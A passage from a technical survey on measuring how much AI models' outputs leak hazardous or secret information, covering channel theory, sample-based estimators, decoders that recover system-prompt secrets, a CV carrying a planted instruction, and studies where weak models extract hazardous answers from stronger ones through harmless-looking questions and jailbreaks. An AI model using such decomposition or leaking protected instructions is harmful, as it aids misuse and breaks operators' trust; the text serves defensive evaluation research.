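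### When one system never leaks more than another

A developer may need only to know which of two systems is safer, for instance a model with a filter or the same model without it. Comparing their min-capacities doesn't settle this. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*, give the following pair:

| Secret | System A: y₁ | A: y₂ | System B: y₁ | B: y₂ | B: y₃ |
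|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

M is about 1.42 for system A and 1.5 for system B. Under every prior, an adversary is at least as likely to guess the secret exactly with system B as with system A. But system A is more useful to an adversary who only wants to know whether the secret is x₃ and who initially considers all three values equally likely. Without either system, this adversary can guess "not x₃" and be right with probability 2/3. System A raises that probability to 25/36, while system B leaves it at 2/3.

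McIver and colleagues prove that system A never leaks more than system B, for any prior and any non-negative gain function, exactly when A is a post-processing of B. This means someone could produce A's outputs by changing B's outputs according to fixed probabilities, without looking at the secret. In matrix terms, A = BR, where R is a channel from B's outputs to A's. In an example from *Quantitative approaches to information protection*, one system reveals each person's country of birth, and another also reveals the state for anyone born in the United States. The first is a post-processing of the second because merging the states gives the country.

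One half of the theorem is the rule that processing an output can't increase the average leak. The other half was a conjecture until 2014, and its proof is geometric. The channels that processing B can produce form a convex set, so if A lies outside it, a flat surface separates A from the set. Shifting and scaling the surface's coefficients gives the gains of an adversary who learns more from A than from B. For the pair above, the only R that would turn B into A contains an entry of −1/12, which can't be a probability, so processing B can't produce A.

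The theorem lets a developer prove, without measuring any leaks, that an output filter doesn't increase the average leak to a perfect reasoner, whatever the reasoner believes or wants. The filter must block or rewrite answers using only their text and random choices unrelated to the secret, which makes the filtered system a post-processing of the model. But the proof doesn't establish that the filter reduces the leak. As we saw earlier, it also doesn't cover single answers, or readers with limited ability who may find the rewritten text easier to use.

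The proof fails if the filter uses information of its own. Suppose a model gives the same vague reply about each of the eight procedures, and a filter blocks replies about any procedure on its list of those that work. A novice asks about procedure 1. With probability 1/8 the filter blocks the reply, and the novice knows that procedure 1 works. Otherwise seven candidates remain. The novice's chance of success is 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4, twice the original 1/8, although the model alone leaks nothing. A developer who adds a filter that consults a list, searches the web or queries a second model to correct mistakes therefore has to measure the combined system.

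Two separately trained models are unlikely to be related by post-processing. If neither can be obtained from the other this way, then by the theorem each leaks more than the other for some adversary, so no ranking of the two holds for every prior and goal.

### Answers about one subject that inform on another

An adversary can also learn about a harmful subject from an answer about a harmless one. Researchers call this Dalenius leakage, after T. Dalenius, who proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that people couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, someone already knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. The average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Turing's height, even if he is not in the database.

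A language model can leak in the same way. Suppose the novice knows that an industry uses one of two materials and considers them equally likely. The novice also knows that the working procedure is among 1 to 4 with probability 0.9 if the industry uses the first material, and among 5 to 8 with the same probability if it uses the second. When the model correctly reports which material the industry uses, the novice's chance of success rises from 1/8 to 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225, a factor of 1.8, although the reply doesn't mention any procedure.

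Alvim and colleagues prove that such a leak can't exceed the capacity of the channel that produced the answer, whatever the correlation. The reply about the materials has two possible values, so it can at most double the novice's chance. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, turned this upper limit into an exact formula, so some correlations come arbitrarily close to it. Because the limit holds for every correlation, the evaluator doesn't have to list every hazardous subject an answer might reveal something about.

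The result applies only if the answer depends on the harmful secret solely through the fact used as the channel's input. A model's reply may depend on anything in its training data, so the input would have to include all of that data, and nobody could fill in the table of output probabilities for every possible input. For a whole model, it is more practical to bound the leak by counting the possible outputs.

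### Counting the possible replies

No entry in a channel is greater than 1, so M can't be greater than the number of possible outputs. Issa and colleagues list this bound among the basic properties of maximal leakage. Applying the bound requires no knowledge of the adversary, the goal or how the model works. The vocabulary in the table has 100,000 tokens, which are the words and word fragments from which a language model builds its text.

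| Form of the reply | Possible replies | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of five options | 5 | 2.3 |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| One token | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 100 tokens | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1,661 |

A yes-or-no reply can at most double any non-negative expected gain. The limit for 100 tokens rules out nothing, because naming one of eight procedures takes only three bits and the limit for even a single token is more than 15 bits. A ten-step task with four options at each step has about a million possible plans, so naming one takes 20 bits, which is still below the limit for two tokens.

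Unlike most of the theory, this limit also holds for people who reason imperfectly. Someone without access to the model can pick one of the N possible replies at random and do whatever they would have done if the model had given it. They pick the right reply with probability 1/N, and their gain from acting on a wrong one can't be negative. Their expected gain is therefore at least 1/N of what it would be with the model. Halpern and Pass's safe example reaches this limit, because the 20 revealed digits are one of 2²⁰ possible replies and multiply the expected payoff by 2²⁰.

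The argument assumes that the person could have written out the possible replies without help, as anyone could with "yes" and "no". But if a model chooses from a list of eight detailed sets of instructions, a novice may learn more from reading the list than from the model's choice.

The count must also include everything the user can observe. A service that answers yes or no but sometimes refuses has three possible outputs. Response times can matter too. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on encrypted remote logins that used keystroke timing to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250. If a yes-or-no service refuses at random with probability r, whatever the secret, M falls only from 2 to 2 − r. But a user can ask again, and n yes-or-no replies allow up to 2ⁿ different transcripts.

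For longer text, counting outputs can greatly overstate the leak. Suppose the model says which half of the eight procedures contains the right one, and phrases each of its two answers in one of 1,000 equally likely ways. It then has 2,000 possible outputs, so the count gives a limit of about 11 bits. But the largest entry in each column is 1/1,000, so M is still 2 and the min-capacity is still one bit. To use the lower figure, an analyst has to know how the probability of each wording depends on the secret, which for free text usually means estimating it from samples.

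A short reply is harmless only if the adversary starts far from success. For someone with no knowledge of the ten-step task, a yes-or-no reply raises the chance of success from about one in a million to at most two in a million. It could raise the chance from 1/4 to 1/2 for someone who already knows nine of the steps, and it could tell the reader with two candidates which one is correct. The evaluator doesn't need to know the exact goal or prior, but does need an upper limit on the adversary's expected gain without the model.

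The bound is therefore most useful for systems that return a label or a coarse score, such as a classifier that flags dangerous documents. A developer could also use it to design a restricted mode for hazardous subjects, in which the model chooses from a few fixed replies. The bound isn't useful for ordinary conversation. To guarantee by counting alone that one reply couldn't identify which of eight procedures works, the developer would have to allow the model fewer than eight possible replies.

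## Estimating leakage from samples of a model's output

Calculating a leak exactly requires every entry in the channel matrix. Nobody can write out this matrix for a language model that answers in free text, because replies of 100 tokens alone could fill 10⁵⁰⁰ columns. Someone with the model's weights can calculate the probability of any one reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but can't do this for every possible reply. Outside evaluators often can't calculate the probability of even one reply, because many commercial services return only text.

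An evaluator can run the model many times and estimate the leakage from its replies. Researchers call this black-box estimation because it requires no knowledge of how the system works inside.

### Counting outputs

The oldest method works as follows:

1. Draw a secret from the prior, run the system on it, and record the secret and the output. Repeat this n times.
2. For each secret, calculate the share of runs that produced each output, and use these shares as the channel's entries.
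3. For each output, choose the guess that these entries favour. For an output that never occurred, choose the secret with the highest prior probability.
4. Calculate how often these guesses are right.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, explain why this fails when there are many outputs. If all N outputs are equally likely, the chance that a particular one is missing from n samples is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. Write u for this chance. The estimated probability of a correct guess is then roughly

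(1 − u) × V(π,C) + u × V(π)

In the earlier example, the model names the correct half of the eight procedures and has 2,000 equally likely outputs. The novice's true chance of success after the answer is 0.25.

| Samples | Share of outputs not yet seen | Estimated chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 0.137 |
| 2,000 | 37% | 0.204 |
| 20,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.250 |

Two samples of free text are hardly ever identical, so the estimate stays near the prior value of 1/8 and the model appears to leak nothing.

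Counting can also overestimate leakage. If every sampled reply is different, each one occurs with exactly one secret, so in the estimated table every reply identifies its secret. An analyst who chooses guesses from this table and scores them on the same samples will report a perfect attack, even if the replies are unrelated to the secret. The analyst therefore has to score the guesses on samples that were not used to choose them.

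### Estimating the best guess with nearest neighbours

Cherubin and colleagues start from the fact that the Bayes vulnerability after an output is the success rate of the best possible classifier, meaning a rule that predicts the secret from the output. Some methods of training classifiers approach this best rate on any system, given enough examples. Statisticians call these methods universally consistent, and any of them can estimate the leak. F-BLEAU, the researchers' software, uses the simplest ones:

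1. Run the system on secrets drawn from the prior, record the pairs of secrets and outputs, and set aside a quarter of them for testing.
2. For each test output, find the most similar training output and predict that its secret is the answer. A variant takes a vote among the k most similar outputs, where k grows slowly with the number of examples.
3. Record the share of wrong predictions, R, and repeat with more training examples until R settles.
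4. Do the same with counting, and keep the method that settles first.
5. Calculate the min-entropy leakage as log₂((1 − R)/V(π)).

Unlike counting, this method can make an informed prediction for an output that doesn't appear in its examples. The table shows how many examples each method needed to come within 5% of the lowest possible error, or within 0.05 where that error was close to zero. The last column gives the better result from two settings of k.

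| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | k nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| The same numbers, more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| 400 real map locations, 115,600 outputs | Over 75,000 | Over 75,000 | 19,948 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, neighbouring outputs always from different secrets | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

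The researchers built the last system to mislead their own method, and text can mislead it in the same way. "Procedure 3 works" and "Procedure 5 works" differ by one character but point to different secrets. To apply the method to a language model, an evaluator has to choose how to measure similarity between replies, and a measure based on spelling or general topic could be a poor choice.

Cherubin and colleagues also compared F-BLEAU with leakiEst, an older tool based on counting. For one set of disguised location data, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. LeakiEst estimated 2.59 bits and F-BLEAU estimated 1.86.

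### Why no method converges fastest on every system

Universal consistency guarantees convergence only as the number of samples grows without limit. For finite samples, Cherubin and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Under this theorem, any two learning methods have the same expected error on outputs missing from their training data, averaged over all possible systems, even if one of them guesses at random. So for any two methods, there is a system on which the first converges faster and another on which the second does.

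An evaluator can't know in advance how many samples are enough, and an estimate that has stopped changing may still be wrong. The vote among k neighbours did worse than random guessing on the system built to make it fail, over a range of sample sizes, before improving.

But the theorem gives equal weight to systems with no pattern, and language is full of patterns. A classifier that already handles text well therefore has an advantage on a language model's replies. Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several methods. If an evaluator tries many and reports the best result, some of the best method's apparent success will be luck, so that method needs a final test on new samples.

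### Estimating g-vulnerability by training a classifier

F-BLEAU covers only the adversary who makes one exact guess. Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, extend the approach to other gain functions by training the classifier to predict the best action instead of the secret:

1. Collect pairs of secrets and outputs, and divide them into a training set and a validation set.
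2. Replace each training pair (x,y) with g(w,x) copies of the pair (w,y), for every action w. This requires gains that are whole numbers and not negative, so the analyst may first have to rescale them or add a constant.
3. Train a classifier on the new pairs to predict the action from the output.
4. Use the classifier to choose an action for each output in the original validation set, and average the gains.

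The copies make actions with higher gains more common in the training data. For the adversary who gains 1 from a success, loses 1 from a failure and gets 0 for abstaining, adding 1 to every gain changes these to 2, 0 and 1. A sample in which procedure 3 works and the answer was "1 to 4" then becomes two copies of "attempt 3" and one copy of "abstain".

For the novice, each of procedures 1 to 4 works in a quarter of the samples with this answer. Attempting any one of them therefore averages half a copy per sample, compared with one for abstaining, so the classifier learns to abstain. For the expert, procedure 1 works in 70% of these samples, so "attempt 1" averages 1.4 copies and the classifier learns to attempt it. Both results match the exact calculation.

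Large gains can make the training set unmanageably large. Romanelli and colleagues offer a second version of their method for evaluators who can choose the system's inputs. This version draws an action first, then a secret for which that action yields a gain, and runs the system on that secret. The training set stays the same size, but the extra randomness made the estimates slightly worse in most experiments.

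One experiment had ten secrets, 16,000 outputs and an adversary allowed two guesses. The true g-vulnerability was 0.892. The researchers trained on 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 samples and used 50,000 for validation. Neural networks came closest to the true value, followed by nearest neighbours, and both were much closer than counting. Counting also did well on systems with only 128 or 400 outputs.

The error has two parts. The first comes from measuring the trained classifier on a limited validation set, and a standard formula bounds it. If gains lie between 0 and 1, about 790 validation samples are enough to measure the classifier's expected gain to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,700 are enough for 0.01. The second is the gap between this classifier and the best possible one. The paper's worst-case bound on that gap is far too loose to use. For the system with 16,000 outputs,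 guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 would require more than a billion training samples if the classifier could learn any rule.

Rare outputs are another difficulty. Romanelli and colleagues note that their method will probably miss the contribution of an output too rare to appear in the samples, and that this contribution may be large if the gain is enormous. If a model names the working procedure once in a thousand runs, as in the earlier example, a thousand samples have a 37% chance of containing no such run, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing one.

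### What a trained decoder proves

A decoder is a program trained to recover a secret, or choose an action, from a system's outputs. Its expected gain can't exceed the posterior g-vulnerability, which is the expected gain of the best possible strategy. The decoder's success rate on fresh samples is therefore a lower bound on the posterior vulnerability, subject to sampling error. For example, if a decoder names the right procedure in 240 of 1,000 test cases, we can be 95% confident that an adversary can succeed at least 21.8% of the time.

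A decoder that fails proves much less than one that succeeds, because a better decoder might succeed. Even a successful decoder needs enough test data to rule out chance. Cherubin and colleagues applied F-BLEAU to the response times of electronic passports, where the secret was whether an attacker had encountered the same passport before. For two countries, leakiEst found no significant evidence of a leak, but F-BLEAU's classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. Cherubin and colleagues took this as proof that attacks exist. But with only about 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 51% could easily be chance.

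To bound the leak, the evaluator also needs a baseline, which is the vulnerability before the adversary sees the output. An experimenter who draws the secrets at random knows the baseline exactly and can subtract it from the decoder's success rate to get a valid lower bound on the leak. But when the adversary has web search or other tools, the evaluator usually has to measure the baseline with another decoder or with people. Both measurements are then lower bounds, so their difference may be higher or lower than the true leak.

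Suppose a web search is enough to narrow the eight procedures to the four that include the right one, but the baseline decoder misses this and succeeds only 1/8 of the time. With the model's answer, which names the same four, the decoder succeeds 1/4 of the time. The measured difference is 1/8, but the true leak is zero because the best adversary could already succeed 1/4 of the time using the web search alone. If the decoder instead misses information in the model's answer, the estimate of the leak is too low.

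An evaluator needs an upper bound on the baseline to prove that a model leaks at least a certain amount, and an upper bound on the result with the model to prove that it leaks no more than a certain amount. The capacities in the previous section provide such bounds but are loose for free text. Cherubin and colleagues mention another bound, which uses the error of the nearest-neighbour rule to limit how low any adversary's error can be. In the eight-procedure example, that rule would be right 25% of the time with unlimited samples, which is the true maximum, but the bound shows only that no adversary could be right more than 46% of the time. The bound is also guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited samples.

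These difficulties concern the best possible adversary. They don't affect the simpler comparison of measured success rates for a particular kind of reader.

### Secrets planted in a model's instructions

Estimation works well when the experimenter controls the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a secret number of one, two, four or eight digits in the instructions of eight commercial models and told the models never to reveal it. They then trained decoders to predict the number from the models' replies to ordinary requests that did not mention it.

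In the main experiments, the researchers drew 1,000 random secrets for each model and length, and collected ten replies for each combination of secret and request. They trained the decoders on 80% of the secrets, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 10%. With two-digit secrets, every number in the test set also appeared in the training set. This is fair because a real adversary could also train on all 100 possibilities. With four-digit secrets, only five of the 98 different test numbers had appeared in training, so a decoder could not rely on having seen the right number before.

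All eight models refused every time they were asked directly for the secret. But the best decoders recovered two-digit secrets in full in every test case for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered four-digit secrets 82% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% by chance. These rates correspond to leaks of about 13.0 and 12.1 bits, out of a possible 13.3. With eight-digit secrets, the best decoders got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance.

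The researchers also report residual entropy, which measures how uncertain the decoder remains about the secret. They calculate it from the logarithm of the probability the decoder gives each correct digit. For a two-digit secret, a decoder that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly scores 6.64 bits.

| Model | Digits recovered, two-digit secrets | Residual entropy |
|---|---|---|
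| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits |

Each figure is the best result over several decoders and requests, so the two figures in each row may come from different decoders. They can also imply very different amounts of leakage. For Grok 4, the residual entropy suggests that the decoder learned only 1.4 bits. But if it recovers 94.5% of digits, it must get both digits right at least 89% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. That is a min-entropy leakage of about 6.5 bits. The figures can differ this much because a decoder can pick the right number most of the time while giving it a low probability. The recovery rate is the relevant figure for an adversary who needs one correct guess.

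GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked one-digit secrets, but decoders recovered little about longer ones. Their residual entropies at two digits were 6.62 and 6.52 bits, and no decoder did better than chance at four digits or more. More training data never helped with these two models, while decoders for the models that leaked most stopped improving after 200 to 400 training secrets. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that the models' replies, not the amount of data, set the limit. That is plausible, but by the no-free-lunch theorem these results can't rule out a leak that a different decoder would find.

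As a check, the researchers trained the same decoders with the secrets shuffled among the replies. The decoders' advantage over chance fell to 0.02 or less, so the high recovery rates are unlikely to have come from a fault in the procedure.

The leak was smaller for ordinary facts about a user. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder had to tell which of 15 facts from one person's profile were in the model's instructions. If each fact is equally likely to be present or absent, the decoder's results correspond to 66% accuracy, compared with 53% for a language model that looked only for explicit mentions. A judge that checks replies for disclosed secrets can therefore miss part of a leak.

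### Measuring influence from inside the model

An evaluator who has the model's weights can instead measure how strongly one part of a prompt influences the next token, as *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) does. A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. *GIF* measures how much Shannon information the next token carries about small random changes to the embeddings of the chosen part.

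An exact calculation is impractical, so the researchers replace the model with a linear approximation that is accurate near the given prompt. Its leak is

½ × the sum over i of log(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ sets the size of the changes and each λᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to changes in one direction. A computer-checked proof shows that, as τ approaches zero, the true value can exceed this one only by an amount that becomes negligible compared with τ.

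In one example, an assistant that screens job applicants reads a CV containing a planted instruction to recommend the candidate. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to this instruction and 27 bits to the employer's criteria. A developer can use these figures to see which text is steering the model, but they don't measure what a reader learns from the recommendation. The method includes no adversary, prior or gain function, and the number of bits depends on the chosen τ. GIF also applies only to text in the prompt, whereas a harmful fact usually comes from what the model learned in training.

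### Why a fact about the world shows only one row

Fairoze and colleagues could observe many rows of the channel by giving a model different secret numbers, but a fact about the world has only one value. If procedure 3 works, every available model learned from a world where it works, so every sample belongs to the same row. To observe the row for procedure 5, an evaluator would need a model trained on the textbooks of a world where procedure 5 worked.

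One row does not determine the leak. Suppose procedure 3 works and a model answers "1 to 4" in 90% of samples. It may know the subject, or it may simply favour the first half of any list:

| | Says "1 to 4" when one of those works | Says "1 to 4" when one of 5 to 8 works | Novice's chance of success after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the subject | 90% | 10% | 0.225 |
| Model that favours the first half | 90% | 90% | 0.125 |

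The second model leaks nothing, because its answers don't depend on which procedure works. An evaluator who asks only about these eight procedures will see the same replies from both models, however many samples they take. The three main ways to substitute for the missing rows each depend on an assumption that the evaluator can't test with the samples.

**Averaging over many questions.** The evaluator asks about many subjects and treats the true answer to each question as a new draw of the secret. If the model names the correct half for 90% of the questions, including those where the second half is correct, a preference for the first half can't explain the result. Most tests of hazardous knowledge use many questions this way.

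Averaging accuracy over many questions assumes that the one the adversary cares about resembles the others. Suppose a model always names the right half on 90 easy questions and does no better than chance on ten hard ones. Its average accuracy is 95%, but it doesn't help an adversary who is missing only the answer to a hard question. The evaluator also needs many different questions, not just many replies. If a model always answers a given question the same way, asking 50 questions 100 times each gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points at 90% accuracy. Treating the 5,000 replies as independent would give an incorrect standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

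The evaluator lists the same eight procedures in a new random order each time and asks the model for the number of the one that works. The secret is the correct number, which changes between runs, so the evaluator can observe all eight rows. A model that always favours the first half of the list will do no better than chance.

But shuffling changes only the labels. A model with no knowledge of the subject will get a perfect score if it picks the procedure with the most technical description and that procedure is the right one. The method therefore assumes that the model picks the right procedure because it works. It also gives the model a complete list of candidates, which an adversary who asks an open question may not have.

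An evaluator can estimate leakage by teaching copies of a model invented facts. The evaluator makes up a harmless subject with eight procedures, picks one at random, and trains a copy on documents that describe it as the one that works. The evaluator trains other copies on different answers, and can then sample every row of the channel matrix and use any of the methods above. Teaching one copy many unrelated invented facts requires fewer training runs, but it assumes the facts don't interfere with one another.

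The result applies to real hazards only if the model handles a recently taught fact as it would one from its original training. The model must also be as willing to discuss the invented subject as the real one. Nikolić and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by training models to refuse harmless questions, and an evaluator could do the same here. Even then, the test covers only memorised facts. It misses the possibility that a capable model might work out from general science which real procedure works, because the evaluator picked the invented answer at random and the model can't reason its way to it.

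## Testing with a language model in the adversary's place

An evaluator who can't fill in the channel for a fact about the world can instead measure how the tested model's answers affect a reader. The reader answers a question on a hazardous subject, sees the model's replies to related questions, and answers again. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a second, weaker language model as the reader, standing in for the adversary.

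### Before and after questioning a stronger model

Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They kept the questions that at least one of two automatic filters flagged as unsafe: 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. For each question, the test had three steps:

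1. The stand-in assigns a probability to each of the four options.
2. It asks the tested model up to six questions, while filters block any question or reply they consider unsafe.
3. It reads the replies and assigns the probabilities again.

The stand-ins were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. The tested models were Llama 3.1 70B, two versions of it with extra protection, and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers compared two ways of questioning. In the first, the stand-in asked questions that each looked harmless. In the second, it used an existing jailbreak method, PAIR, to seek a direct answer to the flagged question.

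The harmless-looking questions gave the stand-ins more information on average. The published article shows the averages only in charts, but Glukhov and colleagues list them in an October 2024 version for a smaller test on Llama 3.1 70B, with 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions. The score is impermissible information leakage (IIL), which rises with the probability the stand-in assigns to the correct answer. The figures after ± are standard errors.

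| Stand-in | Way of questioning | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

The difference between the two ways of questioning was statistically significant in every case except chemistry with Mistral 7B.

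One of the protected models had gone through unlearning, a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%, but the stand-ins still gained information from it. The model may have kept the general knowledge behind the answers. However, the stand-ins gave their first answers immediately, so the measured gain includes anything they worked out for themselves while preparing their questions.

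### How the score ranks changes in belief

Let p be the stand-in's probability for the correct answer before the questioning, and p′ its probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the score as

IIL = p′ log(p′/p)

The definition doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but base 2 gives a result in bits. The researchers rejected a simple comparison of accuracy because it ignores changes in confidence. They also rejected the logarithm alone because it gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same score as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief gives the first rise a higher score.

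The table compares IIL with p′ − p, the additive leakage measured against the true answer for a stand-in that picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option.

| Belief before | Belief after | log₂(p′/p) | IIL in bits | p′ − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 | 2.85 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.91 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
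| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.32 | −0.26 | −0.3 |

IIL ranks the rise from 0.01 to 0.3 above the rise from 0.5 to 1, while additive leakage reverses the order. As we saw earlier, additive leakage is the better guide to expected damage. Multiplying by p′ only partly corrects the ratio, so small starting beliefs still inflate the IIL score.

IIL also gives odd scores to misleading replies. As p′ falls from 0.5 towards 0.18, the score becomes more negative, but as p′ falls further, the score rises back towards zero. A stand-in that becomes certain of a wrong answer therefore scores the same as one that learns nothing. Suppose a stand-in has narrowed a question to two options, and the tested model picks one of them at random. If the stand-in always believes the model, its IIL is 1 bit half of the time and 0 otherwise. Its IIL therefore averages half a bit, even though the stand-in's chance of being right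 is still 1/2.

The article's second measure, the share of initially wrong answers that became right, has a similar fault. Suppose a stand-in gets 40 of 100 four-choice questions right, then reads useless replies and guesses every answer again at random. About 15 of its 60 wrong answers become right, for a success rate of 25%. But about 30 of its 40 right answers become wrong, and this measure leaves them out. An evaluator should therefore also report accuracy on all the questions before and after reading the replies.

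### Expected IIL as a form of g-leakage

Despite these differences, IIL is closely related to g-leakage. Glukhov and colleagues extend their definition to questions with several harmful answers and average it over the replies h that the model might give:

expected IIL = the average over h of [the sum over harmful answers a of p(a|h) log₂(p(a|h)/p(a))]

In their appendix, they rewrite this as a fall in entropy, counting only the harmful answers. They don't mention g-leakage there. The connection below is an inference from their definition and a theorem by Alvim and colleagues, and it appears in neither paper.

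Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives

the average over h of [the sum over a of p(a|h) log₂ p(a|h)] − the sum over a of [the average over h of p(a|h)] × log₂ p(a)

If the adversary updates by Bayes' rule, and the average uses the adversary's own expectations about the replies, the average of p(a|h) is just p(a). The expression then becomes

the average over h of V(posterior) − V(prior), where V(π) = the sum over harmful answers a of π(a) log₂ π(a)

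This has the form of additive leakage, with V as the measure of vulnerability. By the theorem of Alvim and colleagues, any measure that is continuous, convex and never negative is a g-vulnerability. V is continuous and convex, but it is never positive. Each of its terms is at least −0.53, so adding 0.53 for every harmful answer makes it non-negative, and the constant cancels when we subtract. Expected IIL is therefore additive g-leakage for some gain function.

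With one harmful answer, the adversary's action under that gain function is to state a number s between 0 and 1. The gain is log₂ s + 1.44(1 − s) if the harmful answer is correct and −1.44s if it is not, where 1.44 is log₂ e. The best choice of s is the probability p that the adversary actually assigns to the answer being correct, and its expected gain is then p log₂ p. As with Shannon entropy, this adversary wants an accurate forecast of whether the answer is correct, which few people with a harmful goal want.

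The result applies to what an adversary can expect before asking. Suppose the novice wants to know whether procedure 3 works, and expects the model to say which half of the eight procedures contains the one that works. The reply "1 to 4" would double the novice's belief in procedure 3 from 1/8 to 1/4, for an IIL of 0.25 bits, and "5 to 8" would reduce it to 0, for an IIL of 0. The novice considers both replies equally likely, so the expected IIL is 0.125 bits. But if procedure 3 does work, an accurate model always replies "1 to 4", and a test records 0.25 bits. Experiments that score belief in the answer known to be correct measure this second quantity, which the derivation doesn't cover.

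### When a stand-in's probabilities do not follow Bayes' rule

The derivation also needs the stand-in's later beliefs to average back to its earlier ones, which statisticians call the martingale property. It means that nobody can predict from a belief alone which way it will move next.

Language models often lack this property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025, *Martingale Score*) recorded models' beliefs before and after extended reasoning, and tested whether the initial belief predicted the change. They used forecasting questions, arguments from an online forum and decisions on academic papers. Violations were widespread, and models tended to strengthen their initial beliefs. The experiments mainly covered a model's own reasoning and its debates with a copy of itself, so a stand-in reading another model's replies might behave differently.

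*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites an earlier study that found violations even in controlled tests with simple synthetic data. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated roughly by Bayes' rule at first but became less consistent over long interactions. In the early rounds, the beliefs that researchers read from the models' internal states followed the rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

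The measurement also depends on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. Glukhov and colleagues used the probabilities that the stand-in gave to the tokens for the four options. However, He and colleagues warn that neither token probabilities nor a model's own statements of confidence reliably reflect its beliefs, so they had a separate model rate the beliefs expressed in the text. These ratings also contain errors. If a rating of the first belief is too high by chance, the next change will look too low, and the updates will seem predictable when they are not. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) therefore corrects its version of the test for these errors.

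A leakage test can go wrong if the stand-in becomes more confident without learning anything. If its belief in the correct answer drifts from 0.6 to 0.8 after an irrelevant reply, the IIL is 0.33 bits. An evaluator can measure this drift by giving the stand-in replies to unrelated questions and comparing the scores. Fairoze and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled their secrets.

### Misuse uplift

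Comparing success rates avoids the need for well-behaved probabilities. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume an adversary who has a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They define misuse uplift as

the share of tasks completed by attacking the strong model − the share the weak model completes alone

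The first share is this adversary's chance of answering correctly after it receives the strong model's output, and the second is its chance before, so the first minus the second is the additive leakage under exact guessing.

To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't already answer and the strong model wouldn't answer directly. They built their set, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD), in four steps:

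1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions as harder and more harmful ones, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. The researchers kept the 4,042 questions on which three capable models agreed about the answer.
3. They kept the 1,227 of these that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused.
4. They kept questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, answered wrongly in at least four of five runs.

This left 50 biology questions and a smaller cybersecurity set. Qwen2.5 7B acted as the adversary. Without help, it did no better on the biology questions than random guessing, which gets about 25% with four options. The table shows its accuracy when it asked the strong model each question directly, and when it instead asked questions that each looked harmless. The last column is the second accuracy minus the 25 points expected from guessing.

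| Strong model | Direct question | Harmless-looking questions | Approximate uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% | 49 |
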